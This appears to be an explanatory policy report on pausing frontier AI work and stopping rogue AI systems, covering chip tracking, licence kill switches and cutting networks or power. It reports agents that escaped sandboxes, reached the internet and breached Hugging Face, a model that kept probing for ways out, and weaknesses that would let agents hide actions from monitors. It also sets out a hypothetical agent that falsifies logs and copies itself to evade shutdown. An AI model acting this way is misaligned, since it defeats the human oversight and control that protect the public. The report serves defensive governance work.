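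In the July incident, an alarm within an hour of the agents' escape would have left time to act before they breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, the monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had used hindsight from that incident to improve the monitors, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

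A 35-second brake only helps if someone notices the attack, and Anthropic's results on detection are less encouraging. Axios reports that the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Twenty of the attacks went unnoticed every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. RL is riskier than training on text because the model often has tools and room to experiment.

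| When (2026) | Company and what stopped | Why | How long, and what resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in July | OpenAI: internal use of a research model built for long tasks | It kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it | Offline for a time while OpenAI built new safeguards |
| From late July | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | A limited way to run code returned fairly quickly, other work case by case |
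| From early August | OpenAI: work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Signs that Astra might be critically capable in cybersecurity | Some work resumed; much was still waiting on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | The attack and the signs about Astra | Two weeks; the training then resumed |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned frontier RL run | The same, and a wish for more evidence of aligned behaviour | Restarted on 28 August |
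| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Work on alignment and security, after breaches during its own tests | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days; RL training and internal use resumed, without live internet access |

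In the first and least known case, OpenAI took a model offline after finding that it often kept trying when its sandbox blocked it, where earlier models would have stopped and reported back. The same persistence made the model good at long tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi credits the company for taking the model offline even though this set back its own research somewhat. He objects that monitoring a model that keeps trying to escape won't work in the long term, because the model will get better at escaping.

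None of these pauses stopped a whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause while the largest ones stayed on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had told Axios earlier that month that it was pausing some work. The end date of the largest hold comes from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026), and the Anthropic entry comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

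The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models, and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed.

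Since the restart, models have trained in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web material that agents can browse without touching live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a frontier training run should need structured safety documentation before it continues.

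Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. A separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

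OpenAI has also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) says the company withheld the model because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. Withholding a model protects customers and the public from the risks of its release, but does not by itself reduce the risk from copies inside the company, where the July attack began.

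The pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice. OpenAI says the changes to its research environment brought "great cost and delays". But most of the pauses followed an incident. The main exception is the restriction on Astra in August, which responded to signs of a dangerous capability. In each case, the company itself chose what to stop and when to restart.

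### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind those models' abilities. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which has been in force since 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

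There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones catch up, and companies with weaker safeguards end up with the most capable models. The careful developer also loses the revenue and the access to frontier models that its safety research depends on. Keeping an unconditional promise to stop might therefore make the world more dangerous.

On the other hand, the new condition makes a pause least likely when several companies are close together, which is also when each is under the most pressure to cut corners. The condition also depends on a judgement about rivals' progress that outsiders cannot check. And if every developer adopts it, they can all find a model dangerous without any of them stopping.

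Six months later, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments even though the promise was no longer in force. However, pausing part of its training for several weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than the pause it had originally promised, which could have delayed a whole generation of models. The 2026 pauses do not show what either company would do if stopping meant falling behind its competitors.

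### Pausing together

A developer risks less by pausing if its competitors pause too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to arrange this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work of their own. They analyse the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

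Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The scheme depends on tests good enough to justify stopping several companies at once, and a developer that expects to fail them has a reason to test less thoroughly. Notifying competitors that a model has gained a dangerous ability is also risky, because it reveals that the ability is achievable. A warning can name the type of danger without describing the method, but competitors still need enough detail to know which of their own projects to stop.

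Competition law is the main legal obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. An agreement among the leading AI companies to stop developing better products could easily look like a cartel that limits output. Good intentions are a weak defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

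A narrow pause agreement is easier to defend under competition law than a general slowdown. It would cover only the work tied to a failed test, end when the safeguards are in place, and involve no exchange of prices or product plans. European law also allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the lost competition. In 1999, the European Commission exempted a deal in which manufacturers agreed to stop making their least efficient washing machines. But an agreement does not qualify if it eliminates competition in a substantial part of the market. That condition is hard to meet for a pause that works only if every frontier developer joins.

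Developers could also ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Getting a letter would take time, so the companies would need it before an emergency, and it would not prevent private lawsuits.

The loosest version largely avoids the problem, because a company that publishes its own conditions for pausing and keeps to them has made no agreement with its rivals. But the company has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. A legal duty to pause would give that assurance without a private agreement, but only for rivals the law covers, and a developer in another country could carry on.

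## Tracking chips and large computing jobs

An agreement to pause binds only the developers who join it. Before a government can slow or stop anyone else, it has to know where the large collections of AI chips are, who uses them and roughly what for. Gathering this information is part of compute governance, which means tracking, allocating or limiting computing power to influence which AI systems people build and run.

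### Why chips are easier to govern than data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to an AI model, and with the finished model, by how detectable, excludable and quantifiable each is and how few companies control its supply. Something is detectable if outsiders can notice it, excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if people can measure it reliably.

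| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is easy to detect mainly because it uses so much electricity. A server with eight H100s, the leading Nvidia chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. A site of that size needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. In 2026, Barnett finds that the vast majority of AI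 computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But a satellite image doesn't show what the computers inside are doing, and an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

The owner of a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are also easy to quantify, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed to calculate the most work they could have done in a given period.

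Nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share at over 90% in 2023. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Barnett thinks this concentration makes new chips considerably easier to track than chips already on the market.

Even so, some chips get past export controls. CSIS repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number of advanced chips smuggled past US controls at tens of thousands a year. Nvidia, however, said in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).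 Both claims could be true, since tens of thousands of chips are a small share of the world's total. But Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips can matter more than the share, because there only need to be enough for one dangerous training run.

### From the factory to the customer

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of a high-end AI chip. Each chip would have a unique identifier, perhaps based on tiny physical differences between chips. Auditors could compare the registry with the chips in a data centre and find out who last held a missing one. A factory's purchases of materials might reveal that it had made more chips than it recorded. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes also tracking the critical components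 and equipment used to make chips.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors. The harder problem is political. A registry would initially omit smuggled chips and chips in countries that refuse to take part. Barnett adds that governments expecting a future ban might stockpile chips, and that they may not want foreigners to inspect military data centres.

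A registry might show that a cloud company owns 20,000 chips without showing who rents them, and most AI development happens on rented chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss "know your customer" rules like those for banks, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large jobs to regulators.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, introduced a limited version on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count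 as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

The limit is low compared with frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips each capable of 10^15 operations per second would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from China, and it doesn't cover an American developer renting 100,000 chips in Texas. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale also questions the rule's legal basis. BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service,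 because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report monthly, which should give the US government a partial record of where the chips go. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An inspector could compare the two, since a site that uses much more electricity than its declared chips need may have undeclared ones.

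### Reporting a training run in time

Customer checks don't necessarily tell a regulator that a large training run is about to begin. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government before a frontier run, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Timing matters because these runs can be short. For 10,000 chips at the speed and utilisation above:

10^25 FLOP / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

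A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about three days. The EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. If a developer decided on the run the day it started, the run could be halfway done on the smaller cluster, or finished on the larger one, before the notice was due.

Export licensing is slower still. The BIS rule gives operators 90 days to obtain a licence if they already provide restricted companies with more computing power than the limit allows. In that time, 10,000 chips could do about three times the computation needed to reach the EU threshold. An emergency protocol would require notice of a run before it starts. Cloud companies could provide some of that notice, since a customer that wants thousands of chips will usually have to book them in advance.

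### Checking what the chips are doing

A cloud company often already knows how much computing its customers use because it bills them by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. At the speed above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a customer that has paid for 100,000 can't have done a run of that size on the company's chips.

For larger customers, Sastry and colleagues suggest looking at network traffic, which can help distinguish training from inference without anyone reading the customer's data. A cluster that serves the public exchanges a steady stream of messages with the internet, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. Reinforcement learning probably makes the distinction less clear, because much of it is inference. A company that runs thousands of agents internally may also have little outside traffic.

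Other methods could give an inspector firmer evidence. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would keep a secure log of their work, and a developer could later show that log to an inspector. "Proof-of-learning" techniques might let a developer account for the compute used in a training run. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre monitoring as technologically ready, but say that monitoring through special chip features or software has no working prototypes yet.

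A developer could also split a training run among many sites, each too small for regulators to monitor. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data transfers between these sites, though a skilled operator might disguise them.

Visiting a data centre in person can settle some of these doubts, but few people are available to do it. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* says the United States has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Video tours are cheaper, but the research organisation IAPS warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an operator could stage one or use AI to fabricate the video.

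### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Location verification lets inspectors check many chips without visiting them. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to a chip. The chip proves its identity with a secret key in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

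A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds / 2 = 1,000 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Cables rarely run straight and computers take time to answer, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot send it faster than light. Replacing the fibre with radio links, where signals travel about 50% faster, would raise the limit to about 1,500 km. Even then, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was outside mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away.

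Using several landmark servers can narrow the area. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) with a dozen or more servers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but a responder would still need a registry to find a particular building.

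The method is also cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Barnett and colleagues rated hardware-enabled location tracking as lacking even a working prototype in 2025. Their more pessimistic assessment may be compatible with IAPS's, because the software version uses security features that existing chips have.

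A chip can't reply to a ping while it is in a crate, a warehouse, or a data centre cut off from the internet. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another machine can answer in its place. IAPS suggests using pings as a first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive alternative, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. This check would not reveal where the machines are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

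### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, US law did not require location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that go abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

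Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would also accept inspections or statements from the companies themselves, which are weaker checks than pings. Infobae notes that the Act would only show where a diverted chip was and would not let anyone disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, plans a stricter proposal next year, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to operate.

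In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software collects data from servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines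 attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties. The number of GPUs covered is weak evidence about smuggling, because a customer who wants to hide chips has good reason not to install the software on them.

China objected to chip tracking well before the current bill reached this stage. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors", or hidden means of access. Support for the Act in Congress grew in November 2026 amid allegations of Chinese espionage involving Nvidia. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the allegations unfounded. If Chinese companies switch to domestic chips to avoid tracking, the American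 system will not cover those chips.

### Privacy and the trust of foreign buyers

Some critics think a tracking requirement would make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for phones whose encryption the authorities could unlock. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip. In reply, Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the wording it quotes is weaker and only rules out reading the Act as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that could hinder how a chip works. This would stop officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

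Supporters also argue that pings protect privacy, because a chip can confirm its location without sending any of the user's data. This argument works for a simple ping, but Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data about the servers, and customer records and workload monitoring can reveal much more. Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and that a regulator's records of large training runs would attract spies. To limit these risks, they would exclude small-scale computing from controls and use technical methods that reveal as little as possible. They point out that US law already requires businesses to report cash payments above $10,000.

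There is also a commercial objection. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that foreign buyers would see compulsory tracking as a sign of growing US government control over the technology they buy. The Center for AI Safety replies that companies, rather than the government, would show where the chips are, and that data centres cut off from the internet could choose audits instead. That only partly addresses the concern because, according to CSIS, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering to the US government. An international registry might reassure buyers more, though governments would have to agree on who could see it.

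### Whom to call

In an emergency, these records could give responders a list of places where a system might be running and the people who can disconnect it. Suppose a stolen model is carrying out a large cyberattack and needs about 2,000 chips. Responders would start with every site in the registry that has enough suitable chips. They would ask the operators which customers had started using that much computing power since the theft, and whether their traffic looked like inference. The answers might narrow the search to a few customers within hours, if each operator had someone on duty who could respond.

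Sastry and colleagues compare this to how authorities deal with illegal websites. The people behind a site often stay anonymous, but its hosting company can shut down the servers. A cloud company could also shut down a dangerous AI system, even if nobody yet knew who was responsible.

The list would be much longer for a system that needed only a few chips, and it would omit any cluster not in the registry. Responders would also need to know which system they were looking for, which Hugging Face did not know in July. Chip records alone would not have identified OpenAI's agents, but only a few companies could run tens of thousands of frontier agents at once, so investigators could have called each of them on the first day.

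## Slowing or stopping computers from outside the company

Once responders know which building a dangerous AI system is running in, someone has to stop the computers there. The developer is the obvious choice, but it may refuse for commercial or legal reasons, or its controls may no longer work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, adds that the system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or that people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so a protocol shouldn't treat them as unlikely accidents.

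Outsiders have four main ways to slow or stop a company's computers, each affecting more bystanders than the one before. A cloud provider can suspend an account, chips can limit themselves, network companies can isolate a building, and a utility can cut the building's electricity.

### Suspending a cloud account

A cloud provider can cut a customer off remotely. Its staff revoke the account's credentials, the digital keys that give access, and stop the machines the customer rents. This can take minutes once someone has made the decision. The provider can instead throttle the customer by lowering the number of chips the account may use. The side effects depend on the customer. Shutting down one experimental agent would affect few people, but if the account belongs to a software company, the hospitals and banks that use its products lose them too.

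Suspending accounts fails if the system has access that responders don't know about. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. Suppose an agent runs one copy in each of 200 accounts, and the provider finds and closes 190. If the remaining ten copies double every hour, there will be 200 copies again in a little over four hours. The provider therefore has to stop the agent from making new copies as well as close the accounts it knows about.

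Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggest making such growth harder in advance by requiring strict identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, on services a rogue system might use to gather resources. These include cloud computing, online finance and freelance work platforms. An agent operating inside a real company's account would still pass an identity check.

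Responders also have to suspend the right account. If Modal had suspended the account that OpenAI's agents used in July, the agents would have lost one set of tools, but they would still have been running at OpenAI and could have looked for another. Some frontier developers own their data centres or are cloud companies, so no outside provider can suspend them.

### Chips that limit themselves

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of the basic software stored on it, that reports or limits what the chip does. It could restrain a developer that owns its own data centre, or a cluster that nobody was watching. In 2024, CNAS proposed an "operating license" for AI chips, which Axios describes as the ultimate kill switch. Such a licence could work like this:

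1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and a clock or counter that the owner can't reset.
2. A licensing body sends the chip a short message with its identity and an expiry date, and signs the message cryptographically.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until the licence expires.
4. The owner applies for a new licence before then. If the licensing body refuses, the chip slows down or stops when the old licence runs out.

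The message is small enough for the owner to carry it to a chip with no internet connection, an arrangement known as offline licensing.

Under a cap on operations, a chip counts its arithmetic operations and stops when it has used up its allowance. To keep 10,000 chips below a total of 10^25 FLOP, a regulator could allow each chip 10^21, which would last about 29 days at the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples. But 100,000 chips with the same allowance could perform ten times as many operations in total, so the regulator also has to know how many chips the owner has. A simple counter also can't distinguish training from other work, so a cap low enough to prevent a large training run could cut off a service that answers customers' questions.

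Limits on the links between chips slow the training of large models more than they slow the use of finished ones. To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. In a "fixed set" design, each chip communicates at full speed only with a small group chosen in advance. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of computing and 2 seconds of data exchange. If the limit makes the exchange 50 times slower, the step takes 110 seconds instead of 12, so training slows by a factor of about nine. Most finished models need only a few chips per copy, so ordinary services could continue, but so could a dangerous model that was already running. Training methods that exchange less data would also make the limit less effective.

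Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these features in their proposal for a global "Compute Pause Button". Clusters above an agreed threshold could shut down automatically or on a remote command. They add "model locking", which would tie a model to particular hardware, so anyone who stole the weights would also need that hardware to run it. Chip registries and customer checks would show who had the chips, while export controls and production quotas would limit how many there were. They think the plan would fail if it lacked any one of hardware limits, tracking and law. They compare licences and caps to taxes withheld from wages, and later fines and seizures to the collection of back taxes.

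The Pause Button would take effect at a compute threshold. An expert panel, guided by broad tests of ability, would lower that threshold as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly want to prevent dangerous models from being trained, so their proposal is less useful once such a model has escaped. They also accept that some of the hardware features are not ready for use.

### How long a licence should last

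A refusal to renew takes effect only when the current licence runs out, so the length of the licence is the longest possible delay. If expiry dates are spread evenly, the share of chips still running before that point is:

share still running = 1 − (time since refusal / licence length)

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. The table gives the results for an emergency of that length if the licensing body refuses all renewals from the start.

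| Licence length | Renewals per chip per year | Longest delay | Chips still running after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1 hour | None |
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | None |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 2 weeks | 86% |
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days | 98% |

A two-week chip licence is useful in a slow crisis but would do very little against a two-day attack. If a regulator discovered on day 10 that a 90-day training run was breaking the rules and refused to renew the licences, the last chip would stop by day 24, with almost three-quarters of the work still to do.

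Shorter licences make chips more dependent on the licensing service. If the service failed for an hour, about 0.3% of chips on two-week licences would stop, compared with all chips on one-hour licences. The regulator also has to choose the length before an emergency, because it can't shorten licences it has already issued. It could require short licences for the largest clusters and allow longer ones elsewhere.

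A remote stop command would avoid the wait for a licence to expire, but only for chips that receive it. A chip's owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network. A licence is more reliable in that case because it would still expire.

### The security objection

Nvidia opposes such controls. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in means of disabling chips would help hackers and hostile actors. He said it would create a permanent weakness in equipment that hospitals, banks and other services depend on, and damage trust in American technology.

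CNAS had already replied to part of this objection in its 2024 proposal. The owner knows about the mechanism, and the chip only has to check a signature, so a licence needs no hidden access or secret monitoring of the user. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

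The reply is convincing about hidden backdoors but less so about attacks on the licensing system itself. An attacker could stop chips by blocking licence renewals, just as a regulator could by refusing them. The licensing body would have a week to repair the damage before half the chips stopped if licences lasted two weeks, but only 30 minutes if they lasted one hour. A stop command is riskier, because someone who stole the signing key could disable every connected chip at once. The security objection is therefore strongest against the fast controls that an emergency would require. The licensing body could reduce the risk by requiring several independent organisations to sign each command, though this would slow the response. An AI system skilled at hacking could also try to steal the key and renew its own licences.

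For now, the choice between controls built into chips and controls that people operate at the data centre is mostly theoretical. Barnett and colleagues assess 35 measures that could help to halt dangerous AI work. They see no technological hurdle for 15, expect 12 to need significant effort, and say that 8 lack even functional prototypes. Limits built into chips are among the 8 without prototypes. Switches and link limits that people operate at the data centre are among the 15 with no technological hurdle, so a regulator could introduce those much sooner.

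Existing chips would also remain outside the system. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every chip made from today had a licence mechanism, older chips would provide only a tenth of the total after two years. But that tenth would equal all of today's capacity, which is enough to train and run today's frontier models.

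Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could easily check that the factories were idle, for example with satellite images. Barnett and colleagues add that one state might even impose the moratorium on its own as a last resort. The moratorium could delay dangerous AI for a long time but would not stop any system already running.

### Isolating a building from the network

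Disconnecting a data centre from its networks stops an AI system inside from attacking distant targets or copying itself to other sites. The computers can keep running, so investigators can examine the system while it operates. If the operator cooperates, its staff can disconnect the building within minutes. Everyone else who uses the computers there also loses access, including customers with no connection to the emergency.

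If the operator refuses to cooperate, responders need help from the companies that carry its traffic, including transit providers and the internet exchanges where networks meet. Colgan and colleagues find that the legal powers for this are ill-suited, untested or both. Responders also have to block every connection, since one left open may be enough for the AI system to escape.

If 12 companies connect a building to the outside world, and each independently has a 95% chance of disconnecting it within an hour, the chance that all 12 will do so is 0.95^12, or about 54%. A government could improve those odds by preparing a list of connections and contacts for each large site, though the list would not include any connection that an AI system had arranged for itself.

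### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues place disconnection from the power grid last in a sequence of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and costs the most. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, the developer shutting down the model, the operator shutting down the building, and compelled disconnection from the network.

They think a power cut would be most useful in a mid-range emergency, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space. The licence gives the original developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware.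 Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, adapts faster than the defenders, and gives the firm falsified logs that look normal.

If the developer can't shut down the model and nobody can revoke all its credentials, cutting the power might work, provided that the agent can't re-establish itself elsewhere before the authorities detect it and issue an order. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to stop them.

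They identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail today, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate because a trained model could be running at any of many small, inconspicuous sites. It might also have access to computers outside US jurisdiction.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and a grid disconnection is "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. A court could order an unwilling operator to shut down its building,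 but by the time it ruled, the agent might have copied itself to another site.

Even a lawful and immediate grid cut might not stop the computers. A utility can disconnect a site in seconds, but batteries typically keep the machines running until generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In Virginia, the leading US region for data centres, a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres there on backup power for several days, Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave, which freed up electricity for air conditioning without requiring the data centres to stop work (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during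 heatwave*).

Cutting grid power would barely affect some new data centres. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply. Their announced capacity is about 10.6 gigawatts, enough to run more than eight million H100 chips, not counting cooling, though the companies may not have built it yet. At a much smaller off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026, and the site switched to diesel generators.

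Governments would do better to send a shutdown order to the building's operator than to the utility, because the operator controls the generators as well as the grid connection. The operator may also be able to switch off only the racks that host the agent and spare its other tenants. Governments could require large data centres to prepare and rehearse a complete shutdown, including backup power, as a condition of connecting to the grid. The shutdown procedure would need strong protection, because saboteurs would want to use it too.

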